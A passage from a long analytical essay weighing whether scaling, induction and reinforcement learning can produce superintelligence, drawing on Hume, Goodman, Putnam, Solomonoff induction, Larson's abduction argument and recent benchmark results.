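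But the two kinds of progress are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a new network design that is only 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁰ operations, but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with a small computer would have little reason to adopt it, so the gain depends on the compute as well as the idea. Finding better algorithms also takes many experiments, which Kaplan says is one reason compute may still be the most important resource in AI research.

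### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on scale is computer scientist Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that compute has become exponentially cheaper for decades. Programs that have researchers' own understanding of a subject built into them improve quickly at first but eventually stop. Search and learning, which can use as much compute as is available, overtake these programs. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and Cyc would also have been a good one.

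In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recommends methods that can use more compute, but he doesn't promise that any particular method will keep improving. Someone also has to invent the method, and the transformer, the network design behind most language models, dates only from 2017. In a 2025 interview, Sutton questioned whether language models are a good example of his lesson, because they learn from human text instead of from their own experience.

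OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the stronger claim that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes this claim and disputes it. On Altman's view, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor, say ten. Scale would then be enough only while budgets or efficiency kept growing exponentially.

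The essay objects that nobody has shown that intelligence can be measured in equal steps, or even on a single scale. This is a good reason to distrust charts that place superintelligence a fixed distance along a line. It is a weaker objection to the scaling argument, which could still hold if more compute made a model better at nearly everything, even if by different amounts.

### Equal losses, unequal abilities

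A more practical objection is that loss can stay the same while ability rises. Kaplan compared the losses with an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures for five OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
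| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across the three Claude models that share a loss of 0.279.

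The timing of progress fits this account. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the speed-up on several measures coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. One index shows no speed-up, but it is based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that the two companies may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning at different times.

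Loss can also fall without a matching jump in measured ability. According to Techkoll, METR found no break in capability indices to match the sudden fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026. Over several years, ability has clearly risen as loss has fallen, but thezvi warns that almost everything about these models improves with time, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the gain in ability is due to lower loss.

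### Why a low loss doesn't guarantee reliable reasoning

Loss is an average over tokens, but a single wrong token can ruin a long argument. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens depends on one minus sign. If a model gives the correct sign a probability of 50% instead of 99%, its average loss over the proof rises by only 0.0007, but it will get the proof wrong half the time. A good predictor of human text should also predict common human mistakes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind have similarly warned that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy.

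A model can also score high on single tries and still be unreliable. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. The lower figure matters to a user who needs the same task done correctly every day. Small errors also compound within a long argument, as they did in Cyc's, unless the model notices and corrects them.

Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author on Cyc, has one main complaint about the evidence for rapid progress, which is reliability. METR's best-known chart shows the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, this was about sixteen hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus notes that performance is much lower when the required success rate is 80%, and that the tasks cover only software. But he concedes that the 80%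 curve has the same general shape, which suggests that reliability is also improving, with a delay.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adds that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that software can check. Using OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies, he finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. At 80% success, the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. This is evidence against the forecasts, but OpenAI's models could still handle longer tasks in October than in June.

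### Test-time compute

Developers can also use more compute after training, while the model is answering. The simplest way is to have it write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it gives its answer. A network does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, so one that writes a thousand tokens first does roughly a thousand times as much arithmetic before it answers, and it can read its earlier results back from the text. OpenAI notes that this greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its loss. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* describes two versions of GPT-5.5, of which the Pro version uses more compute, takes longer and is more likely to be right.

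Another way is to make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and five hundred have a 99% chance. This only helps someone who can recognise the correct attempt. A proof assistant can do this for formal proofs, and a set of tests often can for programs.

Without such a checker, the model can answer a question many times and use its most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time, but if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Accuracy stops rising because more attempts only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often.

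In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested a model on a set of real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with a single attempt at each, and 56% when at least one of 250 attempts had to succeed. But in subjects without an automatic checker, where the answer was chosen by majority vote or a learned scoring model, results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

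The plateau comes at different points for different models and tasks. Techkoll reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, and that OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their capability comes from this skill and how much from low loss. That would explain why capability indices don't follow loss more closely. Extra tokens also can't fix every kind of error. If a model misreads a picture, reasoning longer from the same misreading will usually still produce a wrong answer.

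### Is this still induction?

The loss curve measures how well a model generalises to unseen text before any reinforcement learning, so it is close to a pure test of induction. Induction is still improving by this test, and it improved faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. But the curve doesn't show what induction could do unaided, because people rarely use a model that hasn't had reinforcement learning.

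Reinforcement learning is partly inductive, because the model generalises from attempts that worked to problems it hasn't seen. But it produces those attempts itself, and in mathematics and programming the reward often depends on a deductive check, such as a proof assistant or running the code. Many systems can also use a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter while they work. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to combining such symbolic tools with neural networks, not to scaling the networks.

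Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and later methods as ways to draw them out. The equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 fit his view, since reinforcement learning may have brought out skills that GPT-4o already had, but they also fit the view that o3 learned new ones. To decide between these views, researchers would have to give the same reinforcement learning to several pretrained models with different losses and see whether the gains level off sooner in models with higher losses. Under either view, the model needed both a low loss and a great many tokens to reach each of the mathematical results of October 2026.

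## Can induction cope with a future that does not resemble the past?

A low loss on text like the training text doesn't show how well a model would perform if the world described in the text changed. Many critics of induction think no amount of training could prepare a machine for such a change, because every lesson drawn from data assumes that the future will resemble the past.

### Hume's dilemma

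David Hume published the argument in 1739. People expect bread to nourish them tomorrow because it always has, and Hume asked what justifies that inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains, he considered two kinds of argument and rejected both. A deductive argument fails because we can suppose without contradiction that bread will be poisonous tomorrow. Arguing from experience that nature will probably stay uniform because it has been so far is circular, since that argument relies on the same inference from past to future.

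Hume thought people draw such conclusions out of habit and couldn't live without doing so. Rathmanner and Hutter trace an older doubt to Sextus Empiricus, a Greek philosopher born around 160 AD, who pointed out that a generalisation from some cases is insecure and that nobody can check every case. They reply that this rules out only complete certainty, which induction doesn't need. Hume's dilemma is harder to answer because it also applies to the claim that a conclusion is probable.

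### Green and grue

Someone who grants that the future will resemble the past still has to say in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain date, say 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then, so an emerald doesn't have to change colour to be grue.

An object is grue if it is first observed before 2050 and is green, or is not observed before then and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is therefore both green and grue. One miner concludes that all emeralds are green and expects the first one dug up in 2050 to be green. Another concludes that all emeralds are grue and expects it to be blue. They use the same data and the same form of inference but make conflicting predictions.

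Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition contains a date. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", which also contains a date. Goodman concluded that we can't tell from a statement's form whether it is safe to generalise. He instead distinguished "green" from "grue" by their history, since "green" has a long record of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none.

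A better reason to prefer "green" may be that a camera can detect green without a clock, whereas it would need one to detect grue. But this only helps someone who already expects cameras to work the same way after 2050.

For every regularity in data collected up to a certain date, there is a rival hypothesis that predicts the same observations until that date and different ones afterwards. Both fit the data perfectly, so a program that learns from the data needs some built-in preference to choose between them. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to shorter programs, and "green until 2050, then blue" is a longer program than "always green". If the date and the second colour take 20 more bits, the simpler hypothesis starts with about a million times the weight and keeps that advantage until 2050.

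### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that every computable predictor has a blind spot. He was attacking Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam treated such a formula as the design for a learning machine and asked for two properties:

1. If the data follow any computable pattern, the machine eventually catches on. From some point onwards, it always gives the correct next observation a probability above one half.
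2. A program can calculate the machine's predictions.

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor of bits, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor rates less likely, given the bits so far, or a 0 if there is a tie. The predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half. Yet the sequence follows a computable pattern, because a short program can run the predictor and apply this rule.

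Laplace's rule of succession makes a good test case. It follows from his assumption that every proportion of red balls in an urn is equally likely at the start. After n bits, of which s were 1s, the rule gives the next 1 a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Putnam's construction then runs as follows:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
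| 01 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 (tie) |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

The result is 010101…, which is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never picks up the pattern. After a million bits it still gives a 1 a probability of 50%, and after one more bit it gives slightly less, even though the next bit is a 1. The rule uses only the counts of 0s and 1s, so it can't represent a pattern in their order.

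A programmer could add a check for alternating bits, but the improved predictor is also a program, so the construction yields a new sequence that defeats it. The same happens after every later improvement.

How much this matters depends on the predictor. The sequence that defeats a predictor can be described using only the predictor's code and a short loop, so a very simple predictor must fail on some fairly simple sequence. For a language model with a trillion parameters, the sequence guaranteed by Putnam's proof could be about as complicated as the model. That sequence is unlikely to arise naturally by accident, but an opponent with a copy of the model could produce it on purpose.

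Carnap thought Putnam was asking for too much. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects that are red at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish such a pattern, so an adequate formula must be able to do so too. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to allow only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. This restriction may be sensible, but it assumes something about the world, and a machine built with it relies on that assumption being true.

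### How Solomonoff induction escapes

Solomonoff induction has Putnam's first property, since it learns every computable pattern. It would pick up 0101… within a few bits. It must therefore lack the second property. To build a sequence that defeats it, a program would have to work out which bit the method assigns the lower probability, and no program can always do that. A defeating sequence exists, but it isn't computable, so it falls outside Solomonoff induction's guarantee, which covers only computable patterns.

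Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, examines whether this is a real escape. He thinks the most promising defence is to treat the programs in Solomonoff's mixture as rival predictors rather than as descriptions of the world. If predictors are scored by the number of bits they would need to compress the data, Solomonoff induction needs at most 100 bits more in total than a rival that is 100 bits long. This holds for any data, with no assumption about where the data came from. The guarantee fits the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument that nobody can prove induction will work, but that it will work if any method does.

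Sterkenburg nevertheless concludes that the defence fails. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's weight M(x) from below, which made it reasonable to count M as a method. But the prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Both the numerator and the denominator rise as the computer finds more programs, so the estimate may go up or down before it settles, and nobody can tell when it has settled. If such methods count as learning machines, Putnam's construction works again. For each of them there is a sequence, computable in the same weak sense, that it never learns. Loosening the definition further does not help, because the same problem recurs for the broader class of methods.

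So there is no universal learning machine, which is a serious problem for anyone who wanted a perfect definition of learning. Solomonoff induction still does nearly as well, in total, as any predictor that a computer could run, but nobody can run Solomonoff induction itself.

Putnam believed that scientists avoid the problem by proposing hypotheses over time and using the first one that the data haven't refuted. He found it incredible that "a moron (or an electronic computer)" could in principle do science without inventing theories. But the scientists' method succeeds only if somebody eventually proposes the right hypothesis. Sterkenburg replies that if a program generates the hypotheses, the diagonal argument applies to the method and the program together. If the hypotheses come from outside, Carnap's machine could use them too. The argument therefore shows a difference between people and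 machines only if no program could reproduce human invention, which Putnam didn't show.

### No free lunch

A later theorem seems to make the problem worse. David Wolpert proved the best-known version in 1996. If every possible way of labelling a set of cases is equally likely, and each prediction counts as simply right or wrong, then every learning algorithm has the same average error on the cases it hasn't seen. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe such "no free lunch" theorems as a formal version of Goodman's riddle.

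The urn of ten balls shows why the theorem is true. After four red balls have been drawn, the other six can be arranged in 64 ways. The fifth ball is red in 32 of them and white in the other 32. If all 64 are equally likely, a prediction of red will be right half the time, and so will a prediction of white.

However, treating all arrangements as equally likely amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided the colour of each ball, so the first four balls carry no information about the fifth. Assuming that every total number of red balls, from none to ten, is equally likely also sounds neutral, but it makes learning possible. Laplace's rule then applies, and the probability that the fifth ball is red is 5/6.

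The theorem assumes that every string of bits is equally likely, which becomes extreme as the data grows. Hardly any long string can be compressed much, so this nearly rules out a world with laws, or even with repeated shapes. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption absurd for any real situation. They ask whether someone who has seen only black ravens should really think the next one is as likely to be white as black.

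This reply defends induction by pointing to the structure people have found so far, so Hume would call it circular. The theorem shows that a learner needs some assumption that its data can't supply. But it is a weak objection to machines, because it applies to people too. Averaged over all those patternless worlds, a doctor's predictions would be no better than a coin toss. Anyone who thinks doctors do better than that has already rejected the theorem's assumption about our world.

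### Changing the programming language

Solomonoff assumes that shorter programs deserve more weight, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a short word for "grue" and none for "green", the hypothesis that emeralds are grue would get more weight than the hypothesis that they are green.

The choice of language for writing hypotheses does limited damage to prediction. If a translator between two languages takes 100 bits, no hypothesis is more than 100 bits longer in one than in the other, so the limit on total error rises by at most about 35. The language matters most at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short run of data, one can choose a language that favours any continuation. They propose giving the predictor everything already known before the new problem begins, since the choice of language has little influence after a long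 history.

An agent that acts has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice of language can make even AIXI, with its unlimited compute, behave stupidly forever. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any routine, such as doing nothing, they construct a language that gives one hypothesis about 99% of the weight. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but if the agent ever does anything else, it goes to "hell" and gets no reward from then on.

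Suppose doing nothing earns a reward of 0.02. The agent believes any other action has a 99% chance of leading to hell, so the expected reward of acting is at most 0.01, and the agent does nothing. As long as it does nothing, the hell hypothesis and the normal one predict exactly the same observations, so it never finds out that it is wrong. More compute wouldn't help, because the agent has made no error in its calculations.

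The same change of language would hardly affect a pure predictor. Every other hypothesis keeps at least one two-hundredth of its old weight, which raises the limit on total error by less than 3. But an agent that earns a reward for each correct prediction could get stuck with a routine that is right only a third of the time, even though guessing by coin flip would be right half the time.

Leike and Hutter agree that such languages are unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. Requiring a short translator into some reference language only raises the question of how to choose the reference. Extra exploration helps more. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But to be sure of eventually finding the best behaviour, an agent may have to try things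 that it expects to be disastrous. In a changing world, it is also risky to stop exploring, because the agent may not notice when its old routine is no longer the best one.

### Negarestani's case

The critic in Glass Bead, the philosopher Reza Negarestani, argues against the idea that induction alone could amount to a mind. He uses three arguments besides those of Hume, Goodman and Putnam.

Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" a past that never happened. No present observation could refute this. An inductive machine therefore assumes that its records of the past are accurate before it makes any prediction. Negarestani also draws on Gödel to argue that if a program can carry out an inductive method, the method's correctness can't be proved from within it.

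Both arguments apply to humans as well as machines. Russell's hypothesis is a problem for every reasoner that has a memory, including one that only deduces consequences from stored facts. And a forecaster, human or machine, can be reliable without being able to prove it.

The third argument is better. Supporters of Solomonoff induction often present his convergence proof as a justification for preferring simple explanations. Negarestani objects that the proof assumes a computable process behind the data. The proof shows only that predictors that assume computability are reliable if that assumption is true. *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*, a news item from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, reports that Sterkenburg also found that the justification doesn't work.

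This seems right as an objection to the claim that mathematics has solved Hume's problem. But a predictor can do without the assumption if it aims only to do about as well as the other predictors it is compared with, and real computers can run a version of this method. For example, a program can combine 1,024 predictors, giving them equal weight at the start and shifting weight towards those that have done well. When used to compress any data, the combination needs at most 10 bits more in total than the best single predictor. If one of the predictors handles the whole record well, including a sudden change, the combination does too. However, it can't do much better than its best member, so someone still has to supply a good predictor.

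Negarestani also concedes that a mind combining induction with deduction and abduction could have avoided the problem he takes from Gödel. His argument is therefore against a pure inductivist, and is much weaker against a system that guesses a lemma, proves it in Lean and runs code to test its other ideas.

### When the rules change

The complaint that induction assumes an unchanging world does not apply to Solomonoff induction, because its hypotheses include every computable change of rules, such as emeralds that are green until 2050 and blue afterwards. In Rathmanner and Hutter's account, such a change only raises the limit on total error. If the rules change once during the first million observations, specifying the time of the change takes about 20 bits, and describing the new rules takes perhaps 100. Those 120 bits add about 42 to the limit, and ten such changes would add about 420.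 If the new rules have nothing in common with the old ones, the reasoner has to learn almost from scratch, but it can still do so.

The limit restricts how much error there can be, but not how much harm an error can do. Russell imagined a chicken whose farmer feeds it every day and finally wrings its neck. The chicken makes only one bad prediction, on the day it dies. Solomonoff induction would have been just as confident if it had only the same feeding record. It would have included the hypothesis that farmers feed chickens until they are fat enough to eat, but given it less weight because it needs a longer program and nothing in the record favoured it.

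An event with no precedent in a narrow record may be routine in a wider one. A chicken that knew what had happened to other chickens would have been less surprised when the farmer killed it. Knowing the cause of a pattern helps even more. Laplace took the Earth to be 5,000 years old and calculated a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would fail to rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will. Text on many subjects can supply both the wider record and the causes, which is a good reason to train a model on it instead of on a single series of numbers.

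Real models have neither Solomonoff's hypothesis class nor the compute to search it. Nobody knows exactly which changes a trained network can represent, and a network could fail to learn some simple new pattern, just as Laplace's rule fails on 0101…. The theory shows that induction can handle change in principle, but not that today's models can.

People have no guarantee that induction will work either. Hume's dilemma applies to them, and so does Putnam's argument if human thought is computable. Some events may be unpredictable for everyone, including, as Karl Popper argued, those that depend on future discoveries. The objection therefore shows only that induction has no guarantee of success. No machine we can build will learn every pattern, and if neither its data nor its prior points to a change, it will learn of the change only afterwards, perhaps with serious consequences. None of these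 theorems shows that people would foresee such a change when machines with the same information wouldn't.

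## Does forming new explanations need a third kind of inference?

When something unexpected happens, a person can come up with a new explanation. Some critics think this takes abduction, and that machines can't do it. If abduction is a separate kind of inference, a machine that only deduces and generalises will never explain anything new, however much compute it has.

### Peirce's schema

In 1903 Peirce reduced abduction to a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* discusses. In slightly simpler words, it goes:

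1. Somebody observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Leverrier and John Couch Adams each reasoned that the pull of an unknown planet would explain this, and observers found Neptune in 1846. Leverrier later applied the same reasoning to a small drift in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet near the Sun, known as Vulcan, which doesn't exist. In both cases, the schema gave astronomers a good reason to look for the planet.

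Peirce held that abduction was the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. A reasoner then uses deduction to work out what else would be true if the idea were right, such as where in the sky a hypothesized planet should be, and induction to judge the idea by how many of those predictions hold.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt found a flaw in this in 1958. The hypothesis A already appears in the second step, so Leverrier must have thought of a new planet before he could use the schema. The schema describes taking a hypothesis seriously, but not inventing one. Frankfurt also doubted that it could narrow the choice of hypotheses, since infinitely many would make the same fact unsurprising. For example, two or twenty planets could have pulled on Uranus. According to the encyclopedia, though, few of these hypotheses would count as satisfactory explanations.

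Most philosophers now use "abduction" for choosing the best of several explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Bas van Fraassen's objection that the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot", because people rarely consider every possible explanation. Vulcan, the planet Leverrier proposed to explain Mercury's drift, is an example. The drift happens because the Sun curves space and time, which nobody in Leverrier's day had considered.

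Philosophers disagree about whether abduction is a separate kind of inference. Peirce held that it has its own standard of correctness, which doesn't reduce to deductive validity or inductive strength. An entry in The Commens Encyclopedia (2000) expresses doubt that he argued for this convincingly. In 1965, Gilbert Harman instead treated induction as a special case of abduction.

### Larson's argument

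Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used Peirce's idea against the whole programme of scaling. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Human-level intelligence needs abduction, in everyday life as well as in science.
2. The three kinds of inference are formally distinct, so no combination of deduction and induction adds up to abduction.
3. Existing AI systems use deduction, induction or both.
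4. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
5. Therefore bigger versions of existing systems won't reach human-level intelligence.

According to *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of Larson's book in The New Atlantis, Larson follows Peirce in finding abduction almost everywhere. Understanding an ambiguous sentence requires guessing what the speaker meant, and even recognising an azalea requires guessing what caused some patches of colour. Larson calls human-level AI a "scientific unknown" that would take a fundamental breakthrough, but he doesn't say that machines could never make such guesses.

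Researchers had already tried to build abduction into machines, but in an interview for TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson dismisses these attempts as variants of deduction and induction. He classes abductive logic programming, from the 1980s and 1990s, as a form of deduction, and Bayesian networks, which calculate the probabilities of causes, as a form of induction.

The argument is weakest in claiming that distinct kinds of inference can't combine to do what a third does. TechTalks gives the example of someone who steps outside and sees a wet street. The sun is shining and the pavement is dry, so it probably hasn't rained, and a street-cleaning tanker is parked nearby. Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings and a tanker comes on 1%. Suppose rain leaves a wet street beside a dry pavement, under a clear sky, 0.1% of the time, while a tanker does so 90% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.2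 × 0.001 = 0.0002 for rain and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the tanker, so the tanker is 45 times as probable, even without counting the sight of it parked nearby.

Estimating the percentages from experience is induction, and multiplying them is deduction. Together they reach the conclusion that was supposed to need abduction. Larson could correctly reply that someone first had to think of rain and tankers as possible explanations. But his argument would then apply only to how a reasoner generates hypotheses, not to how it chooses between them.

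### How his expectations have fared

When GPT-3 was new, Larson thought abduction was "central and irreplaceable" for understanding language, and that attempts to combine deduction with induction were therefore "always doomed to fail". TechTalks listed holding a basic conversation among the abilities that progress on narrow systems did not address.

As of late 2026, language models can converse about almost anything. Either conversation doesn't need abduction, or systems built by pretraining and reinforcement learning can do whatever abduction does. So Larson's argument fails at either its first step or its second.

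One of Larson's main examples is Edgar Allan Poe's detective Dupin, who works out that an orangutan committed two murders. True Detective, a benchmark from 2023, asks models to solve short detective stories by picking the solution from a list. In the original tests, GPT-4 solved 38% of them and human solvers averaged 47%. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 50 of these mysteries, and the best model solved 73%. The stories are public, so some models may have seen the solutions in training. Picking a solution from a list is also easier than coming up with one, as Dupin had to.

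Larson's claim that nobody knows how to program abduction described the state of knowledge in 2021, so it can't support a prediction about every later system. It is still true in the sense that nobody can write down the rules by which a trained network arrives at a hypothesis. But developers didn't need those rules, just as people guessed well for thousands of years before Peirce named abduction. Larson was wrong to expect that developers would need a theory of abduction first.

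A defender could still say that the machines only appear to abduce, as Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* In their view, a language model produces text from learned associations, and its answers look like abduction because the texts it learned from contain human reasoning. This is a useful warning against trusting an explanation because it is fluent. It is much weaker as an argument about superintelligence, because a doctor with a puzzling patient needs the right hypothesis, whatever process produced it.

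### Abduction as search

The main technical reply to Larson is that generating hypotheses is a search problem. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz describes abduction as a search strategy for reaching a promising conjecture in a reasonable time. A program needs a language for stating hypotheses, an order for trying them and a way to test them. Solomonoff's preference for short programs supplies an order for every hypothesis that a computer can express, so a machine could in principle generate them all, and the remaining problem is how much computation the search would take.

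*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) measures how well models perform such a search. Its benchmark, Elenchos, gives a model a formal system and a second version whose rules may have been altered. One such system is the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which all computation consists of applying functions. The model has to decide from the second version's behavior whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

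Working out what is wrong with a faulty calculator is an example of forming an explanation. The calculator gives 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 + 5 = 9, but 8 + 6 = 15. One explanation is that it adds an extra 1 whenever it carries. Now suppose it has a second fault and also subtracts 1 whenever the first number is odd. The two faults cancel for 7 + 5, so it gives the correct answer, 12. Anyone who tests one fault at a time would take this sum as evidence against both.

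Steiglechner and colleagues tested several models, including some frontier models. The models often detected that a system had changed but had difficulty identifying how. They did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. Longer reasoning improved results only modestly, though the researchers call that finding preliminary.

These failures don't show that abduction is beyond computation. If a system allowed 1,000 possible changes to its rules, those changes would form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. An ordinary program could go through the pairs one by one and deduce how each altered system would behave. The results show that language models are still poor at organising such a search, even when every hypothesis is easy to state and check.

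### Choosing, producing and revising

AbductionBench covers much more varied material, from medical cases to failures in cloud computing. It combines 27 existing datasets, two of which test both choosing and writing explanations for the same kind of problem. In ART, a model reads two observations, such as the beginning and end of a short story, and explains what happened in between. The models averaged 84.5% when they chose between two explanations and 38.2% when they wrote their own. In e-CARE, which concerns cause and effect, the averages were 82.8% and 47.5%.

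This supports the view that generating explanations is harder than choosing between them, but the scores may exaggerate the gap. Another model marked each written explanation against a single reference answer, so it may have rejected some good explanations that differed from the reference. A model that guesses between two options is also right half the time, which raises the scores for choosing.

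The scaling argument depends more on whether bigger models generate better explanations. One of the datasets, MedCaseReasoning, asks for a diagnosis without offering a list, and Salimi and colleagues ran three sizes from each of two model families on it. These are the shares of correct diagnoses when the models answered directly:

| Family | About 2 billion parameters | About 4 billion | About 30 billion |
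|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 15% | 25% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 8% | 23% | 42% |

So at least this kind of abduction improves with scale. But the diseases were all in the medical literature already, and larger models retain more of that literature. The table shows that they are better at finding the right known explanation, but not that they can invent a new one.

More reasoning before answering had mixed effects. A chain of thought helped a great deal when the explanation followed from linking premises, raising a small Qwen model's score from 13% to 68% on one such dataset. But it lowered scores on several open-ended tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, fell from 77% to 65% on Matter-to-Mechanism. Extra compute seems to help models more reliably with deriving an explanation than with thinking of one.

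The models also rarely changed their answers. In one task, they had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same name at every turn. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and two went from correct to wrong. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026, and Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or minimized it where they couldn't. People also cling to first impressions, so we would need a comparison with human analysts to show that the weakness is specific to machines. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), concluded that abductive reasoning in language models was still at an early stage.

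### Conjecture before data

Karl Popper thought science advances by bold conjectures, which scientists then try to refute, rather than by generalisation. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim, and the refutation is a deduction. He concluded that science doesn't need induction.

The physicist David Deutsch added that we should judge a conjecture by whether it is "hard to vary". *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) illustrates this with the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter's daughter is bound by a marriage contract to Hades. Any other god or bargain would explain winter equally well. The modern explanation is hard to vary because it relies on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and changing the tilt would change the predicted length of the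 days.

Habaraduwa applies this to machine learning. A network fits its training data well without explaining them, and it often fails on cases unlike them. A good explanation lets us predict cases very different from those we have observed. For example, astronomers can predict that the Sun will die billions of years from now, even though the record of past sunrises alone would suggest that it won't.

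The contrast is real but less sharp than it looks, because probability theory also penalises explanations that are easy to vary. Suppose a vague theory gives each of eight possible outcomes a probability of 1/8, while a precise theory predicts one of them with certainty. Each correct prediction favours the precise theory by a factor of eight, so ten correct predictions favour it by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Popper and Deutsch both reject giving theories probabilities, but here the calculation favours the kind of theory they prefer.

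Popper's account also leaves the origin of conjectures open. He compared the growth of knowledge to evolution by blind variation and selection, and a computer can do both. A model that guesses a lemma and submits it to Lean is closer to his description of science than to someone generalizing from sightings of white swans. Deutsch has argued that a computer could create explanations, because a universal computer can simulate any physical system, including a brain. He thinks the missing part is a philosophical account of how people create them, much as Larson wants a theory of abduction.

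### Einstein's jump

The most detailed recent case for a missing third kind of inference concerns general relativity. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from a diagram that Albert Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. The diagram shows E, the world of sense experience, at the bottom and A, a system of axioms, at the top. A curved line, the jump J, leads from E up to A, and deductions lead from A back down to statements that people can check against E.

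Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, grants that machines can deduce consequences from given assumptions. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. A system that checks which assumptions conflict might have found the mistake, which delayed Einstein by two years.

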